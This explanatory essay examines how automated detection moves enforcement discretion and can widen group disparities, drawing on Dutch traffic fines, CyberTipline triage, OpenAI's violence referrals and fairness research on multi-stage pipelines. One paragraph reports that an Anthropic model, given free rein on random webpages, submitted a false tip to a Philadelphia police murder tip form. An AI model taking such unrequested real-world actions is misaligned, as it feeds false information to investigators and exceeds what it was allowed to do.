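# How automated detection of wrongdoing changes enforcement discretion and disparity

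## What is enforcement discretion, and where does it sit?

Enforcement discretion is the freedom of officials to decide whom to look at, pursue, charge or leave alone when the law allows them to act. Police officers, prosecutors, tax inspectors and the staff of regulatory agencies all have it. It largely determines who ends up with a fine or a criminal record.

Software affects this freedom because it makes offences easier to find. Roadside cameras record speeding cars around the clock, and programs search tax returns and online messages for signs of fraud or abuse. These systems produce leads, which are pieces of information that point to a possible offence and a possible offender. A flag is a lead that software has produced and no person has yet checked. Once flags are plentiful, finding offences no longer limits enforcement, and the main task left is case selection, the choice of which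 leads to investigate, charge or penalise. Whether automated detection widens or narrows the differences between racial and other groups depends heavily on who makes that choice and on what grounds.

### Five decisions in one speeding case

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Netherlands dealt with speeding until 1990. At almost every step, somebody could let the driver go.

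Somebody first had to decide where to send the patrol car, and a driver who sped on a road without one produced no lead. The officers in the car then had to decide what counted as a lead, since a car slightly over the limit may or may not seem worth a second look. *Decision-Making in the Criminal Justice System*, an American work on the choices of police and courts, separates the question of whether to act on a violation from the question of whether to regard the event as a violation. The difference is small for speeding but large for fraud or harassment, because two honest people can read the same message and disagree about whether it shows an offence.

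Next the officers decided whether to stop the car. After speaking to the driver, they gave a warning or a ticket, depending largely on the impression the driver made. Drivers who seemed likely to shrug off a warning got a ticket. Legally, the ticket was an offer not to bring a criminal case if the driver paid. If the driver did not pay, a public prosecutor judged the case afresh and usually proposed a higher sum, but could also lower it or drop the matter. A judge saw the case only after that. At every stage, officials could ask why the driver had been speeding, whether it had happened before and whether anyone had been in danger.

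Most enforcement work involves five decisions: where to look, what counts as a lead, which leads to investigate, whom to charge and what penalty to seek. The same person may make more than one of them, and in the United States a prosecutor makes several. Bellin's *Theories of Prosecution* (2020) treats judging the evidence, choosing charges, setting priorities and plea bargaining as distinct prosecutorial tasks that call for different standards. A decision not to pursue or charge a case that could be pursued is called a declination. Harvard Magazine's *Reassessing Punishments for Misdemeanors* (2025) puts misdemeanour charges at 13 million a year, and in each case the prosecutor could have filed nothing after the arrest.

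Enforcement discretion does not require anyone to break a rule. CALI's *Chapter Three*, the enforcement chapter of an American criminal-law casebook, explains that police and prosecutors typically may enforce any criminal statute in their jurisdiction but, for most offences, have no obligation to do so. They also act on suspicion, a far lower standard than proof. An official can therefore do a great deal to a person, or decline to, long before a court weighs any evidence.

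### Why no agency enforces every law

The most obvious reason for enforcement discretion is capacity, the number of cases an agency can pursue in a given period. In *Police Discretion* (1963), Herman Goldstein describes a city manager who told the city council that overtime parking would rise if there were few checks, while with a police officer at every meter, drivers could expect a summons as soon as their time ran out. The manager asked the councillors to choose a level between those extremes through the budget. No council would pay for an officer at every meter, and the same holds for burglary or tax evasion. Pursuing one offence also leaves less capacity for others. When Philadelphia's district attorney, Larry Krasner, dropped marijuana possession cases in 2018, part of the explanation, according to Bellin, was that the office could use the resources to solve homicides.

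Officials also leave some laws unenforced on purpose, not only for lack of money. *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (Murray, 2025) revisits a survey of American district attorneys that the political scientist Schuyler Wallace published in 1930. Of the roughly 300 who replied, at least nine in ten admitted that they commonly used their discretion over whether to enforce particular laws, and that they never enforced many laws. The usual examples were Sunday closing laws, bans on adultery and parts of the traffic code. Yet for much of the twentieth century, the official account was that prosecutors applied every statute as far as the evidence allowed. Murray argues that the account that has since replaced it, in which prosecutors weigh each case on its own facts, is also a myth, because prosecutors have long declined whole categories of cases, mostly without announcing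 it.

Announcing a policy of not prosecuting a class of offence has become risky for prosecutors. Under a 2023 Texas law, a district attorney who refuses to prosecute a class of offence commits official misconduct, and a Georgia law of the same year lets a commission remove prosecutors who have a stated policy of that kind. An office that programmed its rules for declining cases into software would have a written record of something close to what these statutes forbid, and would be easier to catch than an office that did the same thing without a written rule.

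The breadth of the criminal law enlarges the choice further. In *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, Stuntz (2001) argued that definitions of crimes influence who gets punished much less than people suppose, and that they mainly empower prosecutors, whom he called the system's "real lawmakers". If a code covers far more conduct than anyone means to punish, you can't tell from the code who will go to prison. Huigens (2002), in *What Is and Is Not Pathological in Criminal Law*, replied that Stuntz had misdiagnosed the problem, but did not defend the trend toward broader criminal law. In his rejoinder, *Criminal Law's Pathology*, Stuntz took them both to agree that American criminal law is very broad.

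A 1992 Chicago ordinance shows how much discretion a law can give police. It told them to disperse any group standing around "with no apparent purpose" if an officer reasonably believed that one of them belonged to a street gang, and anyone who did not promptly obey committed an offence. In three years, according to the judgment that CALI reprints, officers issued over 89,000 orders and arrested over 42,000 people. Internal guidelines limited enforcement to designated areas, which the city did not disclose. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down in 1999 because it was too vague. Striking down vague laws does not remove discretion over clear ones such as speed limits, because an officer can still let a speeding driver go.

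Joseph Goldstein argued in *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process* (1960, reprinted 1998) that police decisions not to act set the outer limit of law enforcement, because prosecutors and judges never receive the cases that police don't pursue. Yet hardly anyone sees or reviews these decisions. For example, an officer may let a narcotics suspect go in return for information about another offender, or police may not treat a serious assault as a crime unless the victim signs a complaint. Either choice may be sensible, but Goldstein objected that nobody outside the police was in a position to judge. He proposed continuing outside review of non-enforcement.

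Kenneth Culp Davis, in *Discretionary Justice* (1969), made the same complaint about legal scholarship. Davis wrote that lawyers had an "overdeveloped" body of thought about statutes and judge-made law but had thought too little about the justice that police, prosecutors and other administrators hand out. Davis proposed reforms and rejected the idea that discretion was too elusive to study. Half a century later, Bellin still finds no widely accepted theory of what prosecutors should do with their discretion, beyond a 1935 Supreme Court remark that their interest is "that justice shall be done". This is a problem for anyone who wants to automate case selection, because a programmer needs more definite instructions.

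### Disparity and discrimination

Disparity is a difference between groups in how often they face enforcement, whatever the cause. One possible cause is discrimination, which means treating people differently because of their group.

In a hypothetical town, 1,000 drivers belong to group A and 1,000 to group B. In one month, 40 drivers from A and 20 from B exceed the speed limit by a wide margin, and the police fine each of them under the same rule. Group A now has twice as many fines per driver, which is a disparity even though no official treated anyone differently because of their group.

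Now suppose an officer tears up 20 of the 40 tickets for group A because those drivers belong to group A. Each group ends the month with 20 fines per 1,000 drivers, so discrimination has removed the disparity from the town's statistics. The discrimination would show up only in the selection rate, the share of offenders in each group whom the police pursue, which is 50 per cent for A and 100 per cent for B. A claim about disparity is therefore hard to assess without knowing whether it compares groups per resident, per driver or per offender, and the number of offenders is usually unknown.

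Open Oregon's *Police Discretion*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes legal factors, such as the seriousness of the crime or a prior record, from extralegal ones, such as race, gender or religion. It warns that relying on extralegal factors can lead to discriminatory policing, whether through open prejudice or implicit bias. But a choice about where to look for violations can create disparity even if no officer weighs either kind of factor. In Chicago, a group that lived mostly inside the designated areas would have received more dispersal orders than one that lived mostly outside them, even if every officer had applied the ordinance identically. Whether this was discrimination would depend on the reasons for choosing those areas. Small differences at several stages of enforcement can also compound.

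### Three accounts of what automation does

Some people expect automation to remove discretion, a view Bovens and Zouridis present sympathetically before qualifying it. In one of their examples, the head of the department at the old Dutch student-grants office saw an applicant arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. A computer would not have seen the car. They also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. But a footnote adds that most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily.

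If automation removes discretion, two people who did the same thing should get the same result, whoever handles their cases. Differences between officers and between offices should shrink towards zero. Any remaining disparity between groups should reflect differences in conduct or in how often each group comes within range of the detector.

Bovens and Zouridis think that automation moves discretion from the officer on the street to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. After 1990, Dutch police installed cameras, clerks entered the data, and a central collection agency's computers issued fines without anyone judging the individual case. The fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit was fixed, whatever the circumstances. Prosecutors had previously been able to reduce a fine if a driver proved that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law removed that power. People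 still had to decide how to turn the statute into a program, including which definitions to use, how to make vague terms precise, and which databases to link. Those decisions can be legally wrong. For example, an administrative court rejected the designers' interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses in the grants software.

On this account, front-line variation should shrink, as it also should if discretion simply disappears. But only on this account should outcomes shift for everybody at once when a designer changes a threshold or a definition, with no change in how people behave. A disparity caused by such a setting should be uniform across offices, and an outsider who can inspect the system should be able to trace the disparity to that setting.

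The Dutch evidence is good but narrow, because Bovens and Zouridis studied two large, centralised agencies working under detailed if-then rules. They left open whether policing in general would change in the same way. Even in their speeding case, the police chose where to put the cameras.

For *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2020), Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin did fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court, both of which had adopted predictive software. Police and legal professionals resented the tools, fearing that they would lose their skills and that managers would watch them more closely. They resisted by dragging their feet and obscuring the data. Brayne and Christin conclude that the technology moves discretion to parts of the organisation that are less visible and therefore less accountable. *The uberization of policing* (2020) similarly describes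 officers deciding for themselves how far to trust and use predictions. Brayne's later book, based on fieldwork with the Los Angeles police between 2013 and 2018, describes the department's whole chain of technology use as "mired in discretionary choices", as quoted in Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review* (2020).

If Brayne and Christin are right, the automated step will look consistent, and the variation will appear in what staff enter into the system and which flags they ignore. An audit of the software alone could then find equal treatment while final outcomes stayed as unequal as before. Auditors can catch this by comparing what the software recommended with what officials did, case by case and group by group. A roadside warning often left no record, which worried Joseph Goldstein, but a computer can keep a list of every flag that nobody pursued. The agency again decides whether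 to keep that list and whether to let anyone see it.

These accounts may each hold for different kinds of enforcement. A Dutch speeding fine cost so little to issue that the collection agency could act on nearly every flag, so staff rarely had to choose which ones to pursue. Where a flag only opens an investigation, a person has to read it, gather evidence and perhaps visit someone in person, and automated tips can arrive much faster than investigators can handle them.

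## What happens when there are more leads than investigators can pursue?

In 2025 the CyberTipline, the American system for reporting the sexual exploitation of children online, received 21.3 million reports. About 170,000 came from members of the public, and online companies sent the rest. Many of the companies' reports began as flags from software. Somebody has to find out who was using the account before a report can lead to a penalty, so the process can't be almost automatic, as it can with speeding cameras. Police don't have the capacity to do that for every report.

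### How platforms flag material

Companies find known images and videos with a program that reduces each file to a hash, a string of characters that identifies it, and checks the hash against a list. The main American list comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash, and by the end of 2025 NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. A match is therefore strong evidence about the file but much weaker evidence about the person who uploaded it, who may be an abuser or someone passing on a tasteless joke.

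Matching can't find a new image, or a message in which an adult tries to talk a child into sending one. Companies can look for these with classifiers, models trained on examples to estimate how likely a new image or text is to break a rule. The company chooses the score that triggers a flag, and a lower threshold catches more offenders but also more innocent people. Suppose a platform scans 100 million new images, of which 1,000 are illegal. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the illegal images and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will produce 950 correct flags and about 100,000 mistaken ones. Staff can check the flags before anything goes to the authorities, but reviewers cost money and the work is distressing.

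Federal law requires companies to report the abuse material, enticement of children and child sex trafficking they know about, but searching for such material is voluntary. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* gives a constitutional reason for this. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that NCMEC counts as part of the government under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. If NCMEC told a platform what to look for, the platform might become a government agent too, and courts could exclude the evidence it found.

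The number of leads therefore depends on how hard each company looks and on the law. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 submitted reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three quarters of all company reports. A 2024 statute, the REPORT Act, added enticement and trafficking to the duty to report, and in 2025 reports of enticement rose by 158 per cent and reports of trafficking by 323 per cent. NCMEC attributes both increases partly to the new duty. In the European Union, privacy rules barred voluntary scanning from December 2020 until legislators passed a temporary exemption, and reports to NCMEC for EU countries fell by about 58 per cent during that period. The exemption lapsed in April 2026, and in July the EU announced that it would reinstate it. The swings in reports are too large and sudden to be explained by changes in how much abuse took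 place.

### From the platform to a detective

When a report arrives, NCMEC tries to work out where the user was and may try to locate the victim. Its analysts label new files with the type of content and the child's estimated age, and note details such as violence or the presence of infants. Software then recognises the same files when they come in again, which happens often. In 2025, 48 per cent of the 29.4 million images and 28 per cent of the 26.3 million videos that companies submitted were unique.

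Most reports then go abroad, because American companies have users around the world. In 2025, 77 per cent concerned users outside the United States and 14 per cent had no known origin. Over 2 million reports were traced to the United States, and NCMEC could link 1.9 million of them to a particular state. These go mainly to the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, a network of 61 groups of state and local investigators. A task force can close a report, investigate it or pass it to a local police department.

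The reports vary widely in value. Worldwide, NCMEC escalated about 53,000, or one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Another 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services, which had detected possible abuse images in data for training AI models. Those reports contained no actionable information about an offender or a victim. They also make up most of the 1.5 million reports that NCMEC linked to generative AI, so that total is a poor guide to how many people use AI to make abuse images. NCMEC counted about 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, making or trying to make such images.

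Report counts also don't measure the number of offenders. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says in its child-safety figures that it may file several reports about one user or one piece of content, and that its count includes supplementary reports.

In fiscal 2024, the task forces carried out about 203,000 investigations and made more than 12,600 arrests, or roughly one arrest for every 16 investigations, according to *Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Program*, published by the Justice Department office that funds them (OJJDP). Some of those investigations began with undercover work or a complaint from a parent, so the national figures don't measure the share of tips that police pursue.

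Indiana's Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) task force received 29,635 tips in 2025, conducted 3,164 investigations and made nearly 500 arrests, according to the Indianapolis radio station WIBC. MAX 98.3's *Indiana ICAC Initiative* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the task force received 2,233 tips. It opened 252 investigations in response to tips or citizens' complaints and another 36 on its own initiative. That puts the selection rate for tips at about 11 per cent. Officers made 48 arrests that month and identified one person as a "hands-on" offender, meaning someone who had physically abused a child.

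Many of the tips that Indiana's task force didn't select may be duplicates, or may concern an account that nobody could trace, so an 11 per cent selection rate doesn't prove that the state is neglecting cases. It is harder to tell whether the task force picked the right tips.

### Reports that look the same

Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people at technology companies, law enforcement agencies, NCMEC and civil society groups for the Stanford Internet Observatory report *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. Officers were overwhelmed by the number of reports, but the researchers concluded that the core difficulty was telling them apart. Two reports might each describe a person uploading a single abuse image. Investigating one might lead nowhere, while investigating the other might reveal that the uploader is still abusing a child.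 The officer could not have known from the reports which was which.

In *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, three members of the team, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024), used the interviews to imagine a task-force detective's morning. The detective arrives to find eight new reports on top of several urgent investigations. The first two reports each involve one decades-old image of a child who is now an adult, and an uploader whose name is probably false. Pursuing such reports rarely produces results, but sometimes the uploader is an active abuser who has made a single mistake.

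The third report contains a new and horrific video. The detective spends half an hour on it before realising that the username nearly matches one in another platform's report, which has already gone to a local department. The next three reports concern the same well-known meme, which meets the legal definition of abuse material although the people sharing it meant it as a joke. Closing them takes 15 minutes. If the platform had ticked the form's box for potential memes, NCMEC would have classed the reports as informational and the detective could have skipped them.

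The seventh file matches a known hash, but no employee of the platform has looked at it. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that police need a warrant to open such a file, while other courts have held that a hash match is enough to open it without one. The detective gets a warrant to be safe and finds the same meme again. The last report is a chat in which someone has tricked a child into sending a nude picture and is now demanding money. The offender is almost certainly in West Africa, where the detective can't pursue them, so the detective asks a local department to support the child.

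Only one of the eight reports in this example clearly requires action in the detective's own state, and that action is to help a victim. The example is invented, but the interviewees described the causes behind it. Some companies won't assign engineers to fill in the form's fields properly. NCMEC hesitates to publish instructions for fear of turning platforms into government agents, and it loses technical staff to better-paid jobs in industry. Even when NCMEC links two reports, a police department's software may not display the link.

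Delay made the problem worse because, at the time of the study, platforms had to keep reported material for only 90 days. By the time an officer asked for more, it was often gone. The REPORT Act extended the period to a year, which helps with a backlog but doesn't help officers decide which report to open first.

The interviews are good evidence of what officers find difficult, but they can't show how many of the reports that officers set aside would have led to a child in danger. A task force's own records can't show this either, because it learns the outcomes only of the leads it pursues. The Stanford group recommended that NCMEC and the task forces work with researchers to trace how reports relate to arrests and to the identification of victims. One way to do this would be to investigate a small random sample of the reports that officers would normally close. That would use scarce capacity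 on cases that look hopeless, but without a check like this, a task force could use a bad rule for choosing leads for years without noticing.

### Why companies report too much

In March 2026, the quality of the tips came up in a New Mexico trial involving Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. State officials testified that many of the company's tips were "trash". Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, replied that the company sometimes sent potentially useless tips because of federal reporting law (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*).

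Sinha's reply has some force. The statute makes no exception for old memes, and a company that withholds a report because it looks worthless takes a legal risk for the convenience of the police. But the duty to file doesn't explain why some reports arrive without an upload address or with the meme box blank. The Stanford interviews suggest that those failures depend heavily on how much engineering effort a company is willing to make. NCMEC's data support this. More than 10 per cent of company reports in 2025 lacked enough information to work out where the offence had occurred. NCMEC named 12 companies, including Zoom, Grindr and X.AI, that had filed at least 100 reports and had this problem in more than half of them. By early 2026 it was seeing significant improvements from Grindr, X.AI and Amazon AI Services, so companies could evidently file better reports under the same law.

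Still, companies have an incentive to over-report, and it can be strong. Suppose that failing to report a genuine offence would cost a company $100,000 in penalties and lost reputation, and that filing a report costs $50. The company can expect to save money by filing whenever it thinks the chance of an offence is above one in 2,000. It has no reason to count the time police spend reading the other 1,999 reports. If higher penalties raised the company's loss to $1 million, the break-even point would fall to one in 20,000.

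American banks face much the same calculation. They must send a suspicious-activity report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network when a transaction above a set value looks as though it may involve a crime. Regulators can punish a bank that fails to file, while the law protects banks from lawsuits by customers they report. A cautious compliance officer will therefore file in doubtful cases, and may also file to have something to show an examiner later. Investigators find it even harder to choose among bank reports than among CyberTipline reports, because an abuse image is usually illegal on its face, whereas a run of cash deposits may come from a crime or from a busy week at a restaurant. But investigators can search a database of bank reports for a name they already have, so a report that nobody reads on arrival may still become useful years later.

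A smaller penalty for failing to report, or a fee for filing, would reduce the number of reports, but some genuine cases would go unreported. A more modest remedy would be to penalise empty reports, so that the company pays for some of the time spent reading them. None of these measures would help an officer choose between two equally complete reports that look the same.

### Companies also choose

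The duty to report to the CyberTipline covers the sexual exploitation of children but not a ChatGPT user who describes wanting to shoot people, so an AI company has much more freedom to decide whether to report the second kind of case. OpenAI's figures suggest how much this matters. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for the first half of 2026, whereas the company made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement for possible violence in the third quarter. The two kinds of offence aren't equally common, and nobody outside the company knows how many violent conversations its software flagged. But in cases of possible violence, OpenAI's staff do most of the selection before police see a lead.

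OpenAI first flags conversations using classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. The company notifies police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Staff at a private firm are therefore making the same decisions that a police department makes about a tip.

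In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. A human reviewer considered whether to tell the police, but the company banned the account without telling them. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar attacked a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attack killed eight people and wounded 27 others, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes OpenAI's test at the time for referring an account, which was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the attack that reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user need not mention a target, a means and a time, and that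 it would refer the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

Even if a looser rule would have caught this account, judging that rule requires knowing how many other accounts it would catch, and how many of those users would ever have hurt anyone. O'Leary's letter includes neither figure. The minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the national police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). That review could in principle have supplied the missing figures if the company had published the results. Geist, a Canadian law professor, argued for more transparency about how companies make these decisions, rather than for more reporting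 to police.

Pressure to refer more people has grown since. In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, and the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A lawsuit like this gives companies more to lose from a missed referral, but no more to lose from a needless one. The same incentive led banks to file so many reports.

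OpenAI disclosed its third-quarter total of law enforcement referrals on October 30. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI said that referrals were disrupting violent plots, and linked to news of two cases. In one, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested in June, before the quarter the total covers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Companies that choose which cases to refer may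 also choose which evidence investigators see. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, and the first will deal with violence prevention, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

AI can also produce false leads. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might have information about a real case. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that, according to police, officers knew nothing of the tip until Anthropic told them in October, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. This tip did little harm, but a tip line that has to filter out plausible machine-written messages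 will sometimes also filter out messages from nervous witnesses.

### What officers use to choose

Ease of proof strongly affects which leads investigators pursue. An officer can start work at once on a report that includes an upload address, a time and a file that someone at the platform has already viewed. Without these, the officer may need a warrant just to find out what the report is about. An offender's chance of arrest therefore depends partly on which platform they used, because careful companies send reports that are easier to pursue.

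Location is the next factor, and it affects whether a lead can be pursued more than how high it ranks. A detective in Indiana can do little about an extortionist abroad, however serious the offence, and a report with no known location may never reach a local detective.

Officers rely on severity labels to prioritise the reports that remain. NCMEC's case-management software lets them sort and tailor their queues, and the labels can bring files showing infants or violence to the top. New images also get priority over old ones, because the child may still be in danger. These rules are sensible, but they rank reports by the image, and the Stanford study's central example is an uploader who is far more dangerous than the image suggests. A federally funded project used data from 20 task forces to develop recommendations for prioritising internet investigations, and published its technical report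 in 2016. Eight years later, officers in the Stanford study still felt unable to prioritise accurately.

Local priorities determine how many people are available to read the queue of tips. Indiana's governor made the task force central to public safety policy, and it grew from 470 to 520 officers between January 2025 and February 2026. Its August 2025 campaign emphasised investigations that officers start themselves, through file-sharing networks and undercover chats. These may find abusers whom no platform has flagged, but officers doing this work aren't working through the month's 2,233 tips.

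## How can neutral detection end in unequal enforcement?

Software can flag every group's offenders at the same rate and still leave one group with several times as many penalties per offender, because a flag only starts a case. An official then has to select it for investigation, and a prosecutor or agency has to bring a charge. If a charge counts as punishment, an offender's chance of punishment is the product of three probabilities:

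P(punished) = P(detected) × P(selected given detected) × P(charged given selected)

"Given" limits a probability to offenders whose cases have already reached that stage. Dividing one group's product by the other's gives the overall ratio between them, which equals the detection ratio times the selection ratio times the charging ratio, so modest gaps at each stage can compound. If each probability is 1.25 times as high for group B as for group A, offenders in B face almost twice the risk of punishment (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95).

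### One agency with room for 500 cases

Suppose group A has 8,000 offenders, group B has 2,000, and the local agency can handle 500 cases a year. Suppose also that every flag is correct and every selected case leads to a charge. Patrols catch 300 offenders from A and 200 from B, perhaps because more officers work in B's neighbourhoods. That is 3.75 per cent of A's offenders and 10 per cent of B's, so an offender from B is about 2.67 times as likely to be caught.

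The agency then buys software that flags 90 per cent of the offenders in each group, or 7,200 people from A and 1,800 from B. The detection ratio falls to 1. But the agency can still pursue only 500 people, or one in 18 of those flagged. If it chooses them by lottery, it will pursue about 400 people from A and 100 from B, or 5 per cent of the offenders in each group, and the disparity disappears.

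A supervisor might object that a lottery wastes capacity on first-time offenders, and tell staff to draw the 500 cases only from flagged people who have a police record. Suppose 5 per cent of flagged people in A have a record and 20 per cent in B. Each group then has 360 people in the pool, so a random draw takes about 250 from each. An offender in B is four times as likely to be drawn as one in A. The disparity is larger than it was under patrols, although the software treats both groups identically and the supervisor's rule mentions neither.

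Pursuing every flag would also bring the ratio to 1, but it would take 18 times as many cases. The number of people in B facing punishment would rise from 200 under patrols to 1,800, which B's members might not consider an improvement.

A lottery equalises risk only if detection is equal. Suppose the software flags just 45 per cent of A's offenders, perhaps because many of them use a platform that doesn't scan messages. The ratio between the groups' risks is then 2, whether flags are chosen by lottery or all pursued.

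| How the agency finds and picks cases | Cases from A | Cases from B | Risk for A's offenders | Risk for B's offenders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 300 | 200 | 3.75% | 10% | 2.67 |
| Software flags 90% of both, lottery | 400 | 100 | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Software flags 90% of both, police record required | 250 | 250 | 3.1% | 12.5% | 4 |
| Software flags 90% of both, every flag pursued | 7,200 | 1,800 | 90% | 90% | 1 |
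| Software flags 45% of A and 90% of B, lottery | 333 | 167 | 4.2% | 8.3% | 2 |

The supervisor's rule does so much damage because a police record reflects past policing as well as past conduct. If police catch one group's offenders more often, people in that group will tend to have offended less than others with the same record. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated this effect on four tools that courts and other agencies use to predict reoffending. Using arrest records from Harris County, Texas, they compared people of the same sex and similar age with similar arrests, and found that Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people, depending on the tool. They then used national surveys to estimate how many offences had not led to an arrest, and added simulated offences to people's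 histories. Among people with similar histories of offending, rather than of arrest, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points, though its exact size depends on the surveys and the simulation.

### Can a later stage repair an earlier one?

The multiplication rule requires both factors to describe the same people. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) proved it in *Fair Pipelines* for hiring, where a company first chooses whom to interview and then whom to employ. If the interview stage favours qualified minority candidates by a factor of 1 + ε and the hiring stage favours the same candidates by a factor of 1 + δ, the whole process favours them by (1 + ε)(1 + δ). But a company that picks interviewees by their CVs may treat applicants with good CVs equally and still screen out a larger share of one group's good workers. Similarly, a vendor may show that its software catches equal shares of each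 group's illegal messages without showing that it catches equal shares of each group's offenders whom a prosecutor would charge.

Bower and colleagues also warn that a later stage can't always fix an unfair early one. When the software flags only 45 per cent of A's offenders, the agency could bring the ratio back to 1 by pursuing A's flags at twice the rate of B's. But it would have to know how many of A's offenders the software had missed, and pursuing the two groups' flags at different rates would itself be discrimination.

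Checking each stage separately may miss unfairness in the whole process. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) uses a different standard of fairness, under which similar people should get similar treatment. It shows that a two-stage process built from fair parts can be unfair to any degree, because a decision at the later stage may depend on who else remains. For example, if a detective investigates only the most serious report each day, someone may be investigated for conduct that the detective would have ignored on a day with a more serious report.

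### Locating the unequal treatment

In *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems*, Han, Miller and colleagues (2024) separate the reporter of an incident (such as a 911 caller or a piece of software) from the police who respond to it. They also include whether the person committed a crime, which police data lack. For people of the same race, guilt and context (such as neighbourhood and economic circumstances), the chance of police action equals the chance of a report times the chance of action given a report.

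Because nobody can observe guilt directly, Han and colleagues start from a figure that records can supply. Among reported people in the same context, they take the share of the majority group against whom police act and subtract the corresponding share of the minority group. Their Theorem 2 breaks this gap into its parts. If ξ is the share of a group's reported people who are innocent, then for each group:

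share facing police action = ξ × (rate for the innocent) + (1 − ξ) × (rate for the guilty)

A gap can therefore arise because police treat the two groups' innocent people differently, because they treat the guilty differently, or because a larger share of the people reported from one group are innocent. In the third case, the records can suggest bias against the wrong group. Suppose police act against 50 per cent of the guilty people reported to them and 10 per cent of the innocent, regardless of race. Callers are quick to suspect Black residents, so 60 per cent of the reported Black people are innocent, compared with 20 per cent of the reported white people. Police will act against 26 per cent of reported Black people and 42 per cent of reported white people. The records seem to show bias against white people, although the only bias is that of the callers against Black people.

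Han and colleagues linked 911 calls to police stops in New York and New Orleans. Most of the statistically significant gaps disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people in New York and white people in New Orleans. They attribute the New Orleans result to over-reporting of minorities, partly because they consider police bias against white residents unlikely. They may be right, but that is their judgement rather than a finding from the data, and biased policing could also produce the same figures.

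Proposition 3 deals with "AI-empowered policing", in which the reporter is software so accurate that ξ is close to zero for both groups. The terms for innocent people then drop out, and any remaining gap must come from police acting more often against the guilty people of one group. The agency that requires a police record fits this case. Everyone it flags is guilty, and it pursues 3.5 per cent of the flags from A and 13.9 per cent of those from B. This disparity is hard to complain about because everyone the agency charges did commit the offence, and the unequal treatment is that it leaves a larger share of A's flagged offenders alone.

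A similar pattern appears in child protection, where hotline staff screen calls before investigators look into them. Baron, Doyle and colleagues examined more than 200,000 allegations of maltreatment in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (2023). Calls about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children who faced the same risk of future maltreatment at home. Screeners accounted for at most 19 per cent of this gap and investigators for the rest. The gap was concentrated among children who really were at risk, so the system may have left white children in danger.

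### When most flags are wrong

Proposition 3 is mathematically sound, but few real detectors are likely to meet its condition, because mistaken flags can far outnumber correct ones when offenders are rare, as with the classifier for new abuse images. Suppose software scans 1 million accounts, 0.1 per cent of which belong to offenders. If it catches 95 per cent of the offenders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it produces 950 correct flags and 9,990 mistaken ones. About 91 per cent of the flags are mistaken, so ξ is 0.91. This is much closer to Han and colleagues' airport security scenario, where nearly everyone checked is innocent and a gap mainly reflects how officers treat innocent people. To bring ξ down to 0.05, the software could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 20,000.

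Reviewers like OpenAI's can lower ξ before police see the flags, but they may more readily excuse an ambiguous message from one group than from another.

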